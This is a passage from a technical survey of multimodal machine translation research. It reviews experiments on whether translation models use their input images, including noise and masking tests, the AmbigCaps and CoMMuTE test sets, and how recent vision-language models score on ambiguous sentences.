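The last term penalises large weights, as weight decay does. An image vector that adds no useful information could act as such noise.

There was room for regularisation to help. A standard text-only model with 49.1 million parameters scored 38.33 on the German 2016 test set, while one with 2.6 million scored 41.02. Two recent multimodal systems, with published scores of 39.8 and 39.7, beat the large text-only model but not the small one, so shrinking the model helped more than adding images did.

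Wu and colleagues replaced the image features with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and retrained three multimodal architectures. With two target languages and three test sets, this gave 18 comparisons. The models with real features scored higher in 10 and the models with noise in 8, and the real features led by an average of only 0.08 BLEU points. The models with real features beat the text-only model 14 times, and the models with noise beat it 13 times. The researchers also trained text-only models with different amounts of weight decay, and the best of these matched or beat the multimodal models.

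Wu and colleagues got similar results with video. They trained on 129,955 caption pairs from VaTeX, a collection of short clips with captions in English and Chinese. The text-only model scored 35.82 BLEU, or 36.32 with weight decay, and four multimodal models scored between 36.05 and 36.35. When noise replaced the video features, three of the four multimodal models changed by 0.15 points or less. The fourth, Doubly-ATT, which uses separate attention for the words and the visual input, lost 0.59 points. For models that needed one visual vector, the researchers reduced each clip to 1,024 numbers, which keep little information about the order of events.

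The retrieval model also translated text from IWSLT'14, a corpus of talks with about 160,000 sentence pairs and no pictures of its own, using pictures retrieved from Multi30K. Its score rose from 28.62 to 29.03, but weight decay alone raised it to 29.14. Photographs of people in streets and parks are unlikely to resolve many ambiguities in a talk. *Exploring the Necessity of Visual Modality in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2024) reports that pictures also mostly helped on four text-only datasets. They helped less as the vocabulary became harder to depict, and additional text could take their place.

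### How far the regularisation argument goes

The noise comparison alone doesn't prove that the models ignored their pictures. A model that used them correctly for the 2% of captions that need one might gain 0.4 points on average. Such a gain would easily have gone unnoticed, because the differences in the 18 comparisons ranged from 0.83 points in favour of noise to 0.80 in favour of real features. The gated model's closed gates do show that it ignored the pictures. Doubly-ATT has no such gate, so it may have used them occasionally. The third architecture, Imagination, can't use a picture at test time because it uses images only during training, when it must predict the image vector from the sentence.

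Wu and colleagues also varied the weight decay for Doubly-ATT and the gated model, and neither kept a clear lead over the text-only model. If weight decay and images each added half a point for different reasons, a multimodal model with well-chosen weight decay should have stayed ahead. This result is therefore better evidence that the two gains have the same cause than the matching scores are. The gated model's weights were also slightly smaller overall than the text-only model's, at 97.7% of their size with real images and 95.2% with noise. That fits a shared cause, but the difference is too small to add much support.

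To test what happens when the text is not enough, they then hid all words that appear more than 30 times in Multi30K, except function words such as "the". This removed about 45% of the text. If pictures could only regularise the model, noise should again have worked as well as real image features.

| Model, English–German | No image | Noise | Real image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 11.39 | – | – |
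| Text-only with weight decay | 11.66 | – | – |
| Gated model, the caption's own picture | – | 11.40 | 14.79 |
| Retrieval model, five pictures | – | 12.08 | 16.67 |

Real features now raised BLEU by 3.4 points in the gated model and by 5.3 in the retrieval model, while noise added 0.0 and 0.7. The gated model's result is easier to interpret, because if the retrieval model searched with the complete caption, it would have chosen pictures using words hidden from the translator. In both cases, a design that had ignored pictures when the text was complete used them when words were missing.

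The gates are less helpful here, because a closed gate shows that the image had no effect, but an open gate doesn't show that it helped. In the gated model, the average gate value was 0.047 with real images and 0.032 with noise, so the gate opened for useless input too. The retrieval model benefited more from its images, but its average was only 0.011 with real images and 0.010 with noise.

### Captions that hide a person's gender

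Li, Ataman and Sennrich made the text ambiguous without masking any words. Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", so a translator from Turkish into English needs other information to determine the gender. The researchers took captions from Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million pictures from the web, and removed those containing gendered words such as "woman" or "king", or professions that occurred with only one gender. A commercial system translated the remaining English captions into Turkish, and the models had to translate them back. The dataset, AmbigCaps, has 109,440 gendered English pronouns in 91,601 sentences, compared with 4,181 in 31,014 sentences in Multi30K.

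They trained Wu and colleagues' text-only and gated models on AmbigCaps, along with a simpler model that appends a grid of image features to the encoded sentence. For comparison, they made a Turkish–English version of Multi30K in the same way. The table shows how often the models chose the right gender, averaged over five runs.

| Training and test data | Model | Right pictures | Wrong pictures |
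|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigCaps | Text-only | 73.9% | – |
| AmbigCaps | Gated | 80.9% | 64.4% |
| AmbigCaps | Appended features | 79.4% | 61.3% |
| Multi30K, Turkish–English | Text-only | 67.0% | – |
| Multi30K, Turkish–English | Gated | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Multi30K, Turkish–English | Appended features | 72.2% | 73.6% |

On AmbigCaps, the correct pictures eliminated about a quarter of the gated model's errors, and wrong pictures pushed its accuracy well below the text-only model's. On Multi30K, the multimodal models also beat the text-only model by about 5 points, but they did equally well with wrong pictures. That gain could easily be mistaken for disambiguation without the wrong-picture test, but it can't come from the content of the pictures.

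The study also addresses the concern that Multi30K's test sets are too easy. Li, Ataman and Sennrich tested their English–German models on MultiSense, a set of sentences whose verbs need different translations depending on the picture. Replacing the pictures again changed BLEU by no more than 0.25 points. The models had apparently not learned to use pictures even for sentences that require them. However, some of the verb senses in MultiSense are rare or absent in Multi30K, and a model can't choose a translation it has never seen.

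However, AmbigCaps is three times as large as Multi30K, its captions come from the web, and nearly every sentence has the same kind of ambiguity, with only two possible answers. Li, Ataman and Sennrich leave open whether the number of ambiguous examples matters or their share of the data. They consider the dataset unsuitable for real products because they filtered the captions so heavily, and they also warn that it inherits biases from Conceptual Captions, possibly including gender bias. It may also be easier for a model to tell from a picture whether a person looks male or female than to tell which of two senses a verb has.

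### Better image encoders

All these models used ResNet-50 features. In *On Vision Features in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2022) tested whether a stronger encoder would make a difference. They used the Vision Transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each. They combined it either with Wu and colleagues' gate alone or with a method they call selective attention. In selective attention, each word first collects information from the patches relevant to it, and the gate then controls how much of this information to add.

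With complete captions, the three models that used images scored almost the same. On the German 2016 test set, the gated model scored 41.96 BLEU with ResNet and 41.55 with ViT, and selective attention with ViT scored 41.84. The differences were large when the researchers hid colour words. The text-only model produced the right German colour word, with the right ending, in 25.9% of cases. The gated model did so in 27.2% with ResNet and 35.1% with ViT, and selective attention with ViT in 51.2%. When the researchers hid words such as "man" and "girl", the text-only model was right in 59.5% of cases, the gated model in 60.1% with ResNet and 66.3% with ViT, and selective attention with ViT in 73.0%.

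They also hid up to four nouns per caption and swapped the pictures. These are the BLEU scores for German with four hidden nouns:

| Model | Right pictures | Wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 21.64 | – |
| Gated, ResNet | 21.74 | 20.79 |
| Gated, ViT | 25.30 | 16.66 |
| Selective attention, ViT | 27.29 | 15.80 |
| Selective attention, ViT trained only on Multi30K | 19.63 | 19.63 |

The model in the last row has the same architecture as the one above it, but its image encoder was not pretrained on other pictures. It scores the same with right and wrong pictures. Apparently, 29,000 photographs are too few to learn vision from, even when the captions make the pictures necessary.

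Swin, another transformer-based encoder, beats ViT on most computer vision benchmarks but did worse in these tests. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this to its coarser output of 49 patch vectors, compared with 576 for ViT. Their control, which limited ViT to 49 patches as well, only partly supports this explanation. Swin then did better on hidden words for people and in three of the four tests with hidden nouns, but ViT still led by 5 percentage points on strict colour accuracy. Unlike ViT's features, those from object-detection and captioning networks scored well on complete captions but helped less when words were missing. A designer who chose an encoder by its score on the standard test could therefore pick the wrong one.

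### Translating before the sentence is finished

In simultaneous translation, words are missing without any masking, because the speaker hasn't said them yet. A common method, wait-*k*, reads *k* words before writing the first word of the translation, then alternates between reading one word and writing one.

In *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation*, Imankulova, Kaneko and colleagues (2020) trained multimodal simultaneous translation models on Multi30K captions. A first version of the study overstated the benefit of pictures because of bugs that Ozan Caglayan pointed out. The BLEU scores below come from the corrected code.

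| Target language | Words read before starting | Text-only | Right pictures | Wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | 19.18 | 19.90 | 8.19 |
| German | All | 34.64 | 34.84 | 34.40 |
| French | 1 | 31.23 | 32.49 | 18.00 |
| French | All | 53.55 | 53.78 | 53.10 |
| Japanese | 1 | 21.95 | 23.45 | 17.57 |
| Japanese | All | 35.93 | 35.62 | 35.59 |

As in the masking experiments, the pictures mattered when little text was available but not when all of it was. Even at *k* = 1, the benefit was modest. In German, the right pictures added 0.7 points and wrong ones took away 11, so the image awareness of almost 12 points came almost entirely from the harm done by wrong pictures. A picture can help with translation into Japanese, because Japanese word order often requires early mention of things that English mentions late. After the first three words of "a person rappelling a cliff above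 a body of water", the Japanese translation already has to mention the water. The text-only model wrote "rock" and the multimodal one "sea". Such successes were rare, though. At *k* = 1, the text-only model correctly anticipated 251 of 1,343 such items and the multimodal one 270.

In *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Visual Context*, Caglayan, Ive and colleagues (2020) gained up to 3 BLEU points using features for 36 separate objects in each picture instead of one vector for the whole picture. They also looked at captions that begin with "a woman". After reading only "a", a model translating into French has to choose between *un* and *une*. The sentence is vision-needed at that point, but becomes text-sufficient once the model reads "woman".

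The text-only model never chose *une*. It always followed the prior in its training data, where 69.4% of the French captions that begin with an indefinite article use the masculine form. A multimodal model trained to translate from incomplete sentences chose *une* 72% of the time. The same architecture trained on complete sentences, and then made to start translating after one word, chose it only 18.7% of the time. Every system was right when it started after two words.

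The last comparison is especially useful because the two cases use the same captions, pictures and architecture and differ only in the training task. A model that always had the complete sentence in training made little use of the picture even when it needed it. However, the test covers only captions about women. A model could score 72% by choosing *une* more often in general, and there is no matching figure for captions that begin with "a man".

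### Data, architecture or encoder?

Some of these experiments changed one thing at a time, which makes it possible to compare the explanations.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete or incomplete sentences in training | Captions, architecture, object features | *Une* chosen in 18.7% or 72% of cases |
| Multi30K or AmbigCaps | Turkish–English, gated model, ResNet | Wrong pictures lower gender accuracy by 0.5 or 16.5 points |
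| ResNet or ViT | Gated model, hidden colours | Colour accuracy of 27.2% or 35.1% |
| Gate alone or selective attention | ViT, hidden colours | Colour accuracy of 35.1% or 51.2% |
| ResNet or ViT | Gated model, complete captions | 41.96 or 41.55 BLEU |

The training data seems to have determined whether a model learned to use images at all. The gated model with ResNet features did not use them on Multi30K but did on AmbigCaps, so neither its architecture nor its encoder can have been the main obstacle. When the text was insufficient, the encoder and the method of combining the inputs greatly affected how much a model gained from images. On complete captions, researchers could not measure any advantage from better encoders or methods.

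Ambiguous data isn't always sufficient. The ViT trained only on Multi30K pictures also failed on masked captions. Li, Lv and colleagues didn't combine selective attention with ResNet, so the 51.2% may depend on using both selective attention and ViT. Caglayan and colleagues' attention models, which used a grid of ResNet features, had already gained 12 points on hidden colours in French. This suggests that keeping the regions of a picture separate was important and ViT wasn't essential, though the language and test sentences were different.

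### Models pretrained on far more data

The finding that models ignore images doesn't carry over directly to current vision-language models, which have learned from far more pictures and text than Multi30K contains. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 gain from the right pictures but not from random ones. However, the text alone is still often enough for a good translation. Wang and colleagues used a small text-only classifier to choose which English sentences Qwen3.5-9B should translate into Chinese with the picture. The classifier withheld the picture from 54% of the sentences, and the average COMET score was only 0.3 points lower than when the model always received it.

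Pretraining also hasn't removed the reason early models ignored their pictures. The usual training loss penalizes a model for giving the correct word a low probability, whether or not the picture was needed to predict that word. *VisNec* (2026) points out that this can lead a multimodal model to rely too heavily on language patterns when the picture is redundant. Further training on data with redundant pictures might therefore make a good model worse at using images.

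Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation*, fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL and an older model, IDEFICS 9B, on Multi30K. They used CoMMuTE to measure how often each model gave the correct translation a higher probability than the incorrect one. A model that ignores the picture would score 50%.

| Model | Target language | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With word dropout | With loss weighting |
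|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | German | 75.3% | 69.3% | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | French | 75.0% | 83.1% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Czech | 74.0% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| IDEFICS 9B | German | 68.7% | 65.9% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| IDEFICS 9B | French | 71.8% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| IDEFICS 9B | Czech | 64.3% | 68.7% | 73.3% | 74.0% |

All three models used pictures before any fine-tuning. In German, ordinary fine-tuning made them worse at using pictures. The smaller Qwen3-VL's accuracy, for example, fell from 74.0% to 71.7%. Meanwhile, the average BLEU score of Qwen3-VL 8B on the German Multi30K test sets rose from 34.8 to 39.0, so anyone who looked only at BLEU would have seen a clear improvement. In French and Czech, fine-tuning raised accuracy for all three models.

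Mąka and colleagues suggest that English and German are so similar that the models can learn the task with less help from the picture. Another possible reason is that only the German translators of Multi30K worked without the pictures. Some German training examples therefore pair a picture with a translation that contradicts it, which would teach a model to rely less on the picture. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet. Elliott's old proposal to have translators correct the German training set with the pictures in view would be a good test. The gains in French and Czech may also come partly from better command of the language. IDEFICS's BLEU score in Czech rose from only 10 before fine-tuning to 37 afterwards.

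The last two columns of the table show methods that are meant to strengthen the use of images. Word dropout removes random words from the source sentence during training, much as the masking experiments did. Loss weighting instead looks for words in the correct translation that the picture makes more probable. For each word *y*, it computes

log [*q*(*y* | sentence, picture) / *q*(*y* | sentence)],

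where *q* is the probability that the original model assigns, given the preceding words of the translation. It does the same with a random picture in place of no picture and takes the larger value. Words above a threshold then count nine times as much in training. Most words in Multi30K have values near zero, which fits the older finding that its captions seldom need their pictures.

Both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and language, but the differences between the two are too small to show which is better from three training runs. Mąka and colleagues acknowledge that loss weighting has a built-in limit. It uses the model to identify the words that depend on the picture, so it reinforces the cases in which the model already uses the image and can't find those in which the model should use it but doesn't.

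## Test sets in which the same sentence has two images

Without the pictures, a model can't beat chance on CoMMuTE, the test set Mąka and colleagues used to measure the effect of fine-tuning. That wasn't guaranteed on earlier sets of ambiguous sentences.

### Earlier sets of ambiguous sentences

In 2018, Chiraag Lala and Lucia Specia published Multimodal Lexical Translation, which lists ambiguous words with their translations, each in a sentence with a picture. Futeral and colleagues found that the rest of the sentence was generally enough to translate these words correctly. They made the same criticism of Ambiguous COCO, a set of automatically selected captions. The captions about the motorcyclist and the train, for example, already show which French verb for "passing" is right. MultiSense also centres on verbs, so it may share this weakness. That would be another reason why Li, Ataman and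 Sennrich's models scored almost the same on MultiSense when given the wrong pictures.

A text-only system can easily get even a truly ambiguous sentence right if one reading is more common in the test set. Researchers in text-only translation had already addressed this problem with contrastive test sets, in which a model has to rank a correct translation against an incorrect one. In one set from 2018, the preceding sentence determines which of two translations is correct. Futeral and colleagues replaced that sentence with a picture.

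### How CoMMuTE works

The first full release of CoMMuTE contains 155 short English sentences, each built around a different ambiguous word. Futeral and colleagues took 29 of them from the 2018 text-only set and wrote the rest. For each sentence, they found two pictures, on Google Images or among their own photographs, that each clearly show one meaning. The pictures don't have to illustrate the whole sentence. Native speakers then wrote one translation per picture in French, German and Czech. Two translations per sentence would make 310, but French and Czech each have 308 different translations and German has 300, so a few sentences apparently lack a pair in some languages. Professional translators later added Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Some studies still use an earlier version with only 50 sentences.

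A model doesn't have to translate anything. It receives the sentence, one picture and both translations, and the test compares how probable it finds each translation. The measure is perplexity. If a translation *y* has *n* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th token the probability *q*ᵢ, based on the sentence, the picture and the preceding tokens, then

PPL(*y*) = (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

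A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that its average uncertainty per token was equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The exponent corrects for length, because a longer translation nearly always has a lower probability.

The model's answer counts as correct if the translation that fits the picture has the lower perplexity. The model answers twice per sentence, once for each picture, and the CoMMuTE score is the share of correct answers. A text-only model computes the same two perplexities for both pictures, so it ranks the same translation first each time and is right once. It therefore scores exactly 50%, unless a sentence's two translations have equal perplexity.

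### A worked example

One of the sentences is "We'll have to get rid of that mole." The correct French translation ends in *grain de beauté* if the picture shows a skin blemish and in *taupe* if it shows the animal. The table shows invented perplexities for three models, all of which assign a higher probability to the *taupe* translation when given only the text.

| Model | Picture | PPL, *grain de beauté* | PPL, *taupe* | Preferred | Correct? |
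|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ignores the picture | Skin | 2.4 | 1.8 | *taupe* | No |
| A | Animal | 2.4 | 1.8 | *taupe* | Yes |
| B: shifts, but not enough | Skin | 2.1 | 1.9 | *taupe* | No |
| B | Animal | 2.7 | 1.6 | *taupe* | Yes |
| C: follows the picture | Skin | 1.6 | 2.3 | *grain de beauté* | Yes |
| C | Animal | 2.7 | 1.5 | *taupe* | Yes |

Models A and B both get one answer out of two, although the picture has no effect on A and moves B in the right direction. To separate them, let *D* be the logarithm of the perplexity of *taupe* minus that of *grain de beauté*. *D* is positive when the model prefers the skin reading. Its values with the two pictures can be written as

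*D*(skin) = *b* + *e* and *D*(animal) = *b* − *e*.

Here *b* is the preference the model has whichever picture it sees, essentially its text prior, and *e* is the effect of the picture. The model gets both answers right only if *e* is larger than the absolute value of *b*.

| Model | Text prior *b* | Effect of the picture *e* | CoMMuTE score | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.29 | 0 | 1 of 2 | No |
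| B | −0.31 | 0.21 | 1 of 2 | No |
| C | −0.11 | 0.48 | 2 of 2 | Yes |

A joint score gives credit only when both answers are right, so a text-only model scores 0% instead of 50%. This applies the definition of image use from the start of this reference to ranking. But a joint score doesn't distinguish A from B either. That requires a margin such as *e*, the average amount by which the correct translation beats the incorrect one.

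The ordinary score does limit what the joint score can be. If *R* is the share of sentences with both answers right and *W* the share with both wrong, the ordinary score is

accuracy = ½ (1 + *R* − *W*).

*R* therefore lies between 2 × accuracy − 1 and the accuracy. A model with 75% accuracy gets both readings right for 50% to 75% of the sentences, and the share is close to 50% if the model rarely gets both wrong.

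### Two systems built to use the picture

Futeral and colleagues retrained three earlier multimodal systems, including Wu and colleagues' gated model, and all of them scored between 49% and 51% in French, German and Czech. Their own system, VGAMT, scored 67.1% in French, 59.0% in German and 55.6% in Czech.

VGAMT adds small trainable layers and two kinds of image features to mBART, a large multilingual text model. mBART was first trained further on millions of sentence pairs, mostly from film subtitles, and its weights were then frozen. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, provides one vector for the whole picture. MDETR, an object detector, provides vectors for individual regions and links them to phrases in the sentence. The model can use the CLIP vector when processing any word, but it can use a region's vector only for words that MDETR has linked to that region.

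Futeral and colleagues trained VGAMT to translate Multi30K captions and, at the same time, to fill in hidden words in about two million English captions from the web, using the picture and the remaining words. They hid a quarter of the words so that the model couldn't do well without the picture. They also removed one component at a time.

| Version of VGAMT, English–French | CoMMuTE accuracy | BLEU, Multi30K 2016 |
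|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.1% | 67.2 |
| Without the hidden-word task | 52.0% | 67.7 |
| Without CLIP's vector | 50.3% | 66.4 |
| Without the MDETR regions | 63.0% | 66.7 |
| Any word can draw on any region | 64.6% | 67.0 |

The hidden-word task and the CLIP vector were essential, while the detected objects contributed only a few points. This agrees with the earlier retraining experiments, in which models learned to use pictures only when the training task required them. But the version without the hidden-word task was also trained on two million fewer pictures, which may explain part of the drop. BLEU again did not reflect the difference, and was slightly higher without the task.

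Training VGAMT still requires captions with human translations, and translating the 30,000 Multi30K captions into German cost €23,000. *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZeroMMT, which is trained without human translations. ZeroMMT adapts NLLB, a text-only multilingual translation model, to use pictures as well. Like VGAMT, it learns to fill in hidden words in English captions. To preserve its ability to translate, a second part of the training loss penalises differences between its word probabilities and the original NLLB model's on captions that NLLB translated.

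ZeroMMT needs both the penalty and the hidden-word task. With the penalty alone, the smallest model scored 50.3% on CoMMuTE, averaged over six languages. With the hidden-word task alone, it scored 58.9%, but its average BLEU score on ordinary test sets fell to 14.1. With both, it reached 56.9% and 32.7 BLEU. The penalty discourages use of the image, because NLLB had no access to the pictures and its translations of ambiguous captions follow its text prior. Giving the penalty more weight lowered the CoMMuTE score. The largest version, with 3.3 billion parameters, reached 65.0% in French and between 58.9% and 62.9% in the other five languages.

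### Does the model misread the picture or overrule it?

A model that scores 67% still gets many answers wrong. It may have failed to recognise what the picture shows, or recognised it without changing its preference, as model B did. VGAMT made some errors of the second kind. Given "The beam seems to be moving" and a picture of a ray of light, it preferred *poutre*, a wooden beam, with a perplexity of 1.41, to the correct *rayon*, with 1.85. With a picture of a wooden beam, the perplexity of *rayon* rose to 2.62, so the picture did have the right effect.

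Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Role of Imagery in Multimodal Machine Translation*, measured how common such cases are. They added a second comparison, which keeps the translation fixed and changes the picture. Let P(*i*, *t*) be the perplexity of translation *t* with picture *i*, and let *a* and *b* now stand for the two readings. For reading *a*, the two comparisons are

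ranking translations: P(*i*ₐ, *t*ₐ) < P(*i*ₐ, *t*_b)

ranking pictures: P(*i*ₐ, *t*ₐ) < P(*i*_b, *t*ₐ)

and the same holds for *b* with the letters swapped. They call the resulting scores TextCoMMuTE and ImageCoMMuTE. TextCoMMuTE is the original CoMMuTE score. Each also has a group version, which gives a sentence credit only if both of its comparisons come out right. In the example above, model B gets full marks for ranking pictures, since *grain de beauté* is more probable with the skin picture (2.1 against 2.7) and *taupe* with the animal (1.6 against 1.9).

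Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested three English–French systems on 154 sentences: a simpler VGAMT with only the CLIP vector; CLIP-Trans, which learned to translate without pictures but accepts them; and the gated model. They also trained versions of the gated model with the gate fixed partly open. The table's shares with both comparisons wrong were calculated from their other figures, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point or two.

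| System | Translations: accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Pictures: accuracy | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAMT, CLIP only | 63% | 26% | 0% | 81% | 66% | 4% |
| CLIP-Trans | 51% | 3% | 1% | 58% | 22% | 6% |
| Gated model | 50% | 2% | 2% | 51% | 11% | 9% |
| Gated model, gate fixed at 0.25 | 52% | 10% | 6% | 51% | 12% | 10% |

For 66% of the sentences, both pictures moved VGAMT's probabilities in the right direction, but it chose both translations correctly for only 26%. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues conclude that models can interpret pictures meaningfully, but that their text prior is too strong for the pictures to change which translation they choose. They also tested two other explanations. Leaving out the words that both translations begin with made the scores slightly worse, and rescaling the models' confidence did not change how they ranked translations.

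Their conclusion fits VGAMT well. The evidence is weaker for CLIP-Trans, though it got both picture comparisons right much more often than both wrong. The gated model got both right about as often as both wrong, as expected if the pictures affected it at random. Forcing its gate open made the pictures matter more, but nearly as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. So the challenge to the view that models use vision poorly holds for a model that had learned to use pictures, but not for the older design on which much of that view is based.

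The 63% and 81% scores come from the same four perplexities, so the gap between them doesn't mean that VGAMT has two separate abilities. On a log scale, the margins for ranking translations and for ranking pictures have the same sum, so the picture has the same effect in both comparisons. When VGAMT ranks translations, that effect has to outweigh the text prior, whereas when it ranks pictures, the effect only has to outweigh any tendency of one picture to make both translations more probable. For VGAMT, that tendency seems to be much smaller than the text prior.

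An experiment with ZeroMMT supports this account. Futeral and colleagues exaggerated the picture's influence without retraining the model. Where *f*text is the output of the text-only model and *f*image that of ZeroMMT, they used

*f* = *f*text + *γ* (*f*image − *f*text).

With *γ* = 1, this is ordinary ZeroMMT, whose largest version averages 61.6% on CoMMuTE. Accuracy rose to 65.8% with *γ* = 1.5 and to 71.7% with *γ* = 3. Amplifying a random effect wouldn't have helped, so the image must already have been shifting the model toward the correct translation on many sentences that it got wrong. On ordinary test sets, where the picture is seldom necessary, the average BLEU score fell from 37.6 to 36.8 with *γ* = 1.5 and to 28.8 with *γ* = 3.

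### Scores of recent models

General vision-language models have since surpassed these specialised systems. In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ranked the CoMMuTE translations with eight open models, including two they built on a multilingual translation model. The table also includes Mąka and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL, and results for Multilingual OpenFlamingo, a general model used as a comparison for ZeroMMT.

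| Model | French | German | Czech | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated model | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.0% | – | – |
| VGAMT | 67.1% | 59.0% | 55.6% | – | – |
| ZeroMMT-3.3B | 65.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Multilingual OpenFlamingo | 68.5% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.9% | 74.7% | – | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.2% | 76.7% | – | 79.0% | 74.4% |
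| TowerVision-9B | 78.8% | 72.0% | – | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.0% | 75.3% | 74.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned with word dropout | 85.3% | 76.0% | 80.8% | – | – |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL's accuracy of 85.3% in French means it got both readings right for at least 71% of the sentences. For the other vision-language models from 2025 and 2026, this minimum is between 44% and 65%, depending on the language. With only about 150 sentences per language, an accuracy of 75% has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. In German, the newer models improve on VGAMT by much more than that, but the order among the newer models is uncertain.

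Ordinary translation scores are again poor predictors of how well a model uses pictures. TowerVision-9B had the best Multi30K scores of the eight models in all three languages tested, but on CoMMuTE it led only in French, by 0.6 points. A training method that helps one kind of model also may not help another. When Mąka and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 8B on a hidden-word task like VGAMT's, its accuracy in German was 69.8%, compared with 69.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy in French was slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. They used only Multi30K captions for the task and suspect that it needs far more pictures.

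The ranking test requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which commercial services often don't provide. This is one reason the table contains only open models of modest size. In the four-condition study with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models translated the CoMMuTE sentences instead.

### Ranking translations and producing them

Pan and colleagues point out that CoMMuTE requires a model only to score candidate translations, not to write one. Scoring is easier because the test supplies both senses and the right words for them. Multilingual OpenFlamingo ranked the Czech translation that fitted the picture above the alternative 59.1% of the time, better than VGAMT, but its own Czech translations of Multi30K captions were unacceptably poor, scoring just 3.3 BLEU.

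Researchers have also used CoMMuTE as an ordinary translation test, but the usual scores miss much of what the ranking measures. In French, VGAMT scored 32.2 BLEU and its text-only counterpart 34.5. For one sentence containing the word "bow", the text-only model wrote *noeud papillon*, a bow tie, for both pictures. VGAMT correctly wrote *noeud* for the ribbon and *arc* for the weapon, but the reference translation for the ribbon was *ruban*, so BLEU did not count *noeud* as a match.

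*OmniFusion* (Koneru, Huck and Niehues, 2025) used COMET for the same purpose. Its system passes image and audio features from one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to a text-only translation model, Seed-X. For German, Seed-X alone scored 82.4, ZeroMMT-3.3B 83.5, TowerVision-9B 85.0 and the better version of OmniFusion 85.1. ZeroMMT and TowerVision differ by 11 percentage points when they rank German translations, but by only 1.4 points on COMET.

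For this reason, one annotator also checked the German translations of the first 50 sentences by hand, judging only the ambiguous word. OmniFusion expressed the right meaning with both pictures for 18 sentences and TowerVision for 23 (46%). A text-only system would score 0. TowerVision's score is close to the minimum of 44% that its ranking accuracy implies, so at least for this model, the ability to rank translations seems to carry over to producing them. The sample is too small to say more, and the annotator could see which meaning was correct.

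Annotators for ZeroMMT compared its French translations of 100 CoMMuTE examples with those of the text-only NLLB model. They preferred ZeroMMT's in 34 cases and NLLB's in 2, and saw no difference in the other 64. On 100 Multi30K captions, which rarely need the image to be translated correctly, they preferred ZeroMMT's translations in 9 cases and NLLB's in 11.

### Easy sentences and clear pictures

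CoMMuTE sentences average six or seven words. *The case for evaluating multimodal translation models on text datasets* (Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) argues that these sentences lack the complexity of ordinary text, and recommends testing every system on news articles as well. The gated model, which does well on Multi30K, scored 1.3 BLEU on English–German news from 2019, while a good text-only system scored 40.6. Wang and colleagues note that CoMMuTE consists mostly of sentences whose meaning depends on the picture. It therefore can't test whether a model wrongly follows a picture when the words already settle the meaning.

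Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2023) have made the sentences, translations, pictures and a scoring script available for public download, so newer models may have seen them in training. Memorising the translations alone couldn't raise a model's score above 50%, because it would make both translations more probable with either picture. To score higher from memory, a model would have to remember which translation belongs to which picture, and nobody has shown that this has happened.

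The choice of pictures is probably a more serious limit, since Futeral and colleagues looked for pictures that leave no doubt about the meaning. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues collected four more pictures for each reading, then searched for the pairs on which each model did best and worst. VGAMT ranked both pictures correctly for 92% of the sentences with its best pairs and 33% with its worst. The 92% is weak evidence of understanding, because choosing the best of 25 pairs raised even the gated model from 11% to 48%. The 33% is more informative, because it shows that VGAMT's probabilities sometimes moved in the right direction even with pictures selected to make it fail, whereas the gated model fell to 0%.

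## How current models translate ambiguous sentences freely

When a model writes its own translation instead of choosing from a list, several different words may be right, as *noeud* and *ruban* were for the ribbon bow. Scoring the translation requires finding how it renders the ambiguous phrase and judging whether that meaning fits the picture. Pan and colleagues used a language model to do this for VIDA, their set of 2,500 English sentences for translation into Chinese.

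### How 3AM and VIDA selected their sentences

Most of VIDA's sentences come from an earlier dataset. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *3AM*, collected 26,000 English captions with pictures and Chinese translations. To find ambiguous captions, they used a word-sense model, which estimates how likely each dictionary sense of a word is in its sentence. The closer two senses are in probability, the higher the ambiguity score. Their examples with two senses fit the formula

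score = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|,

so a word whose senses have probabilities of 55% and 45% scores 0.9, and one with 70% and 30% scores 0.6.

This method finds some captions that need their picture, such as "A green gecko is seen on a palm", where the palm could be a tree or a hand. But a word that is ambiguous to a program may be clear to a human reader. Ma and colleagues cite a caption about people on skis who "are being taped". T5, a text-only model, translated this as audio recording, while VL-T5, its counterpart with image input, correctly translated it as video recording. Most human translators would probably have guessed video from the words alone.

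Training on 3AM taught these older models to use pictures. The models trained on it beat their text-only counterparts by a large margin, while those trained on Multi30K or on a set of chat messages performed about the same as theirs or worse. This agrees with what Li, Ataman and Sennrich found with AmbigCaps.

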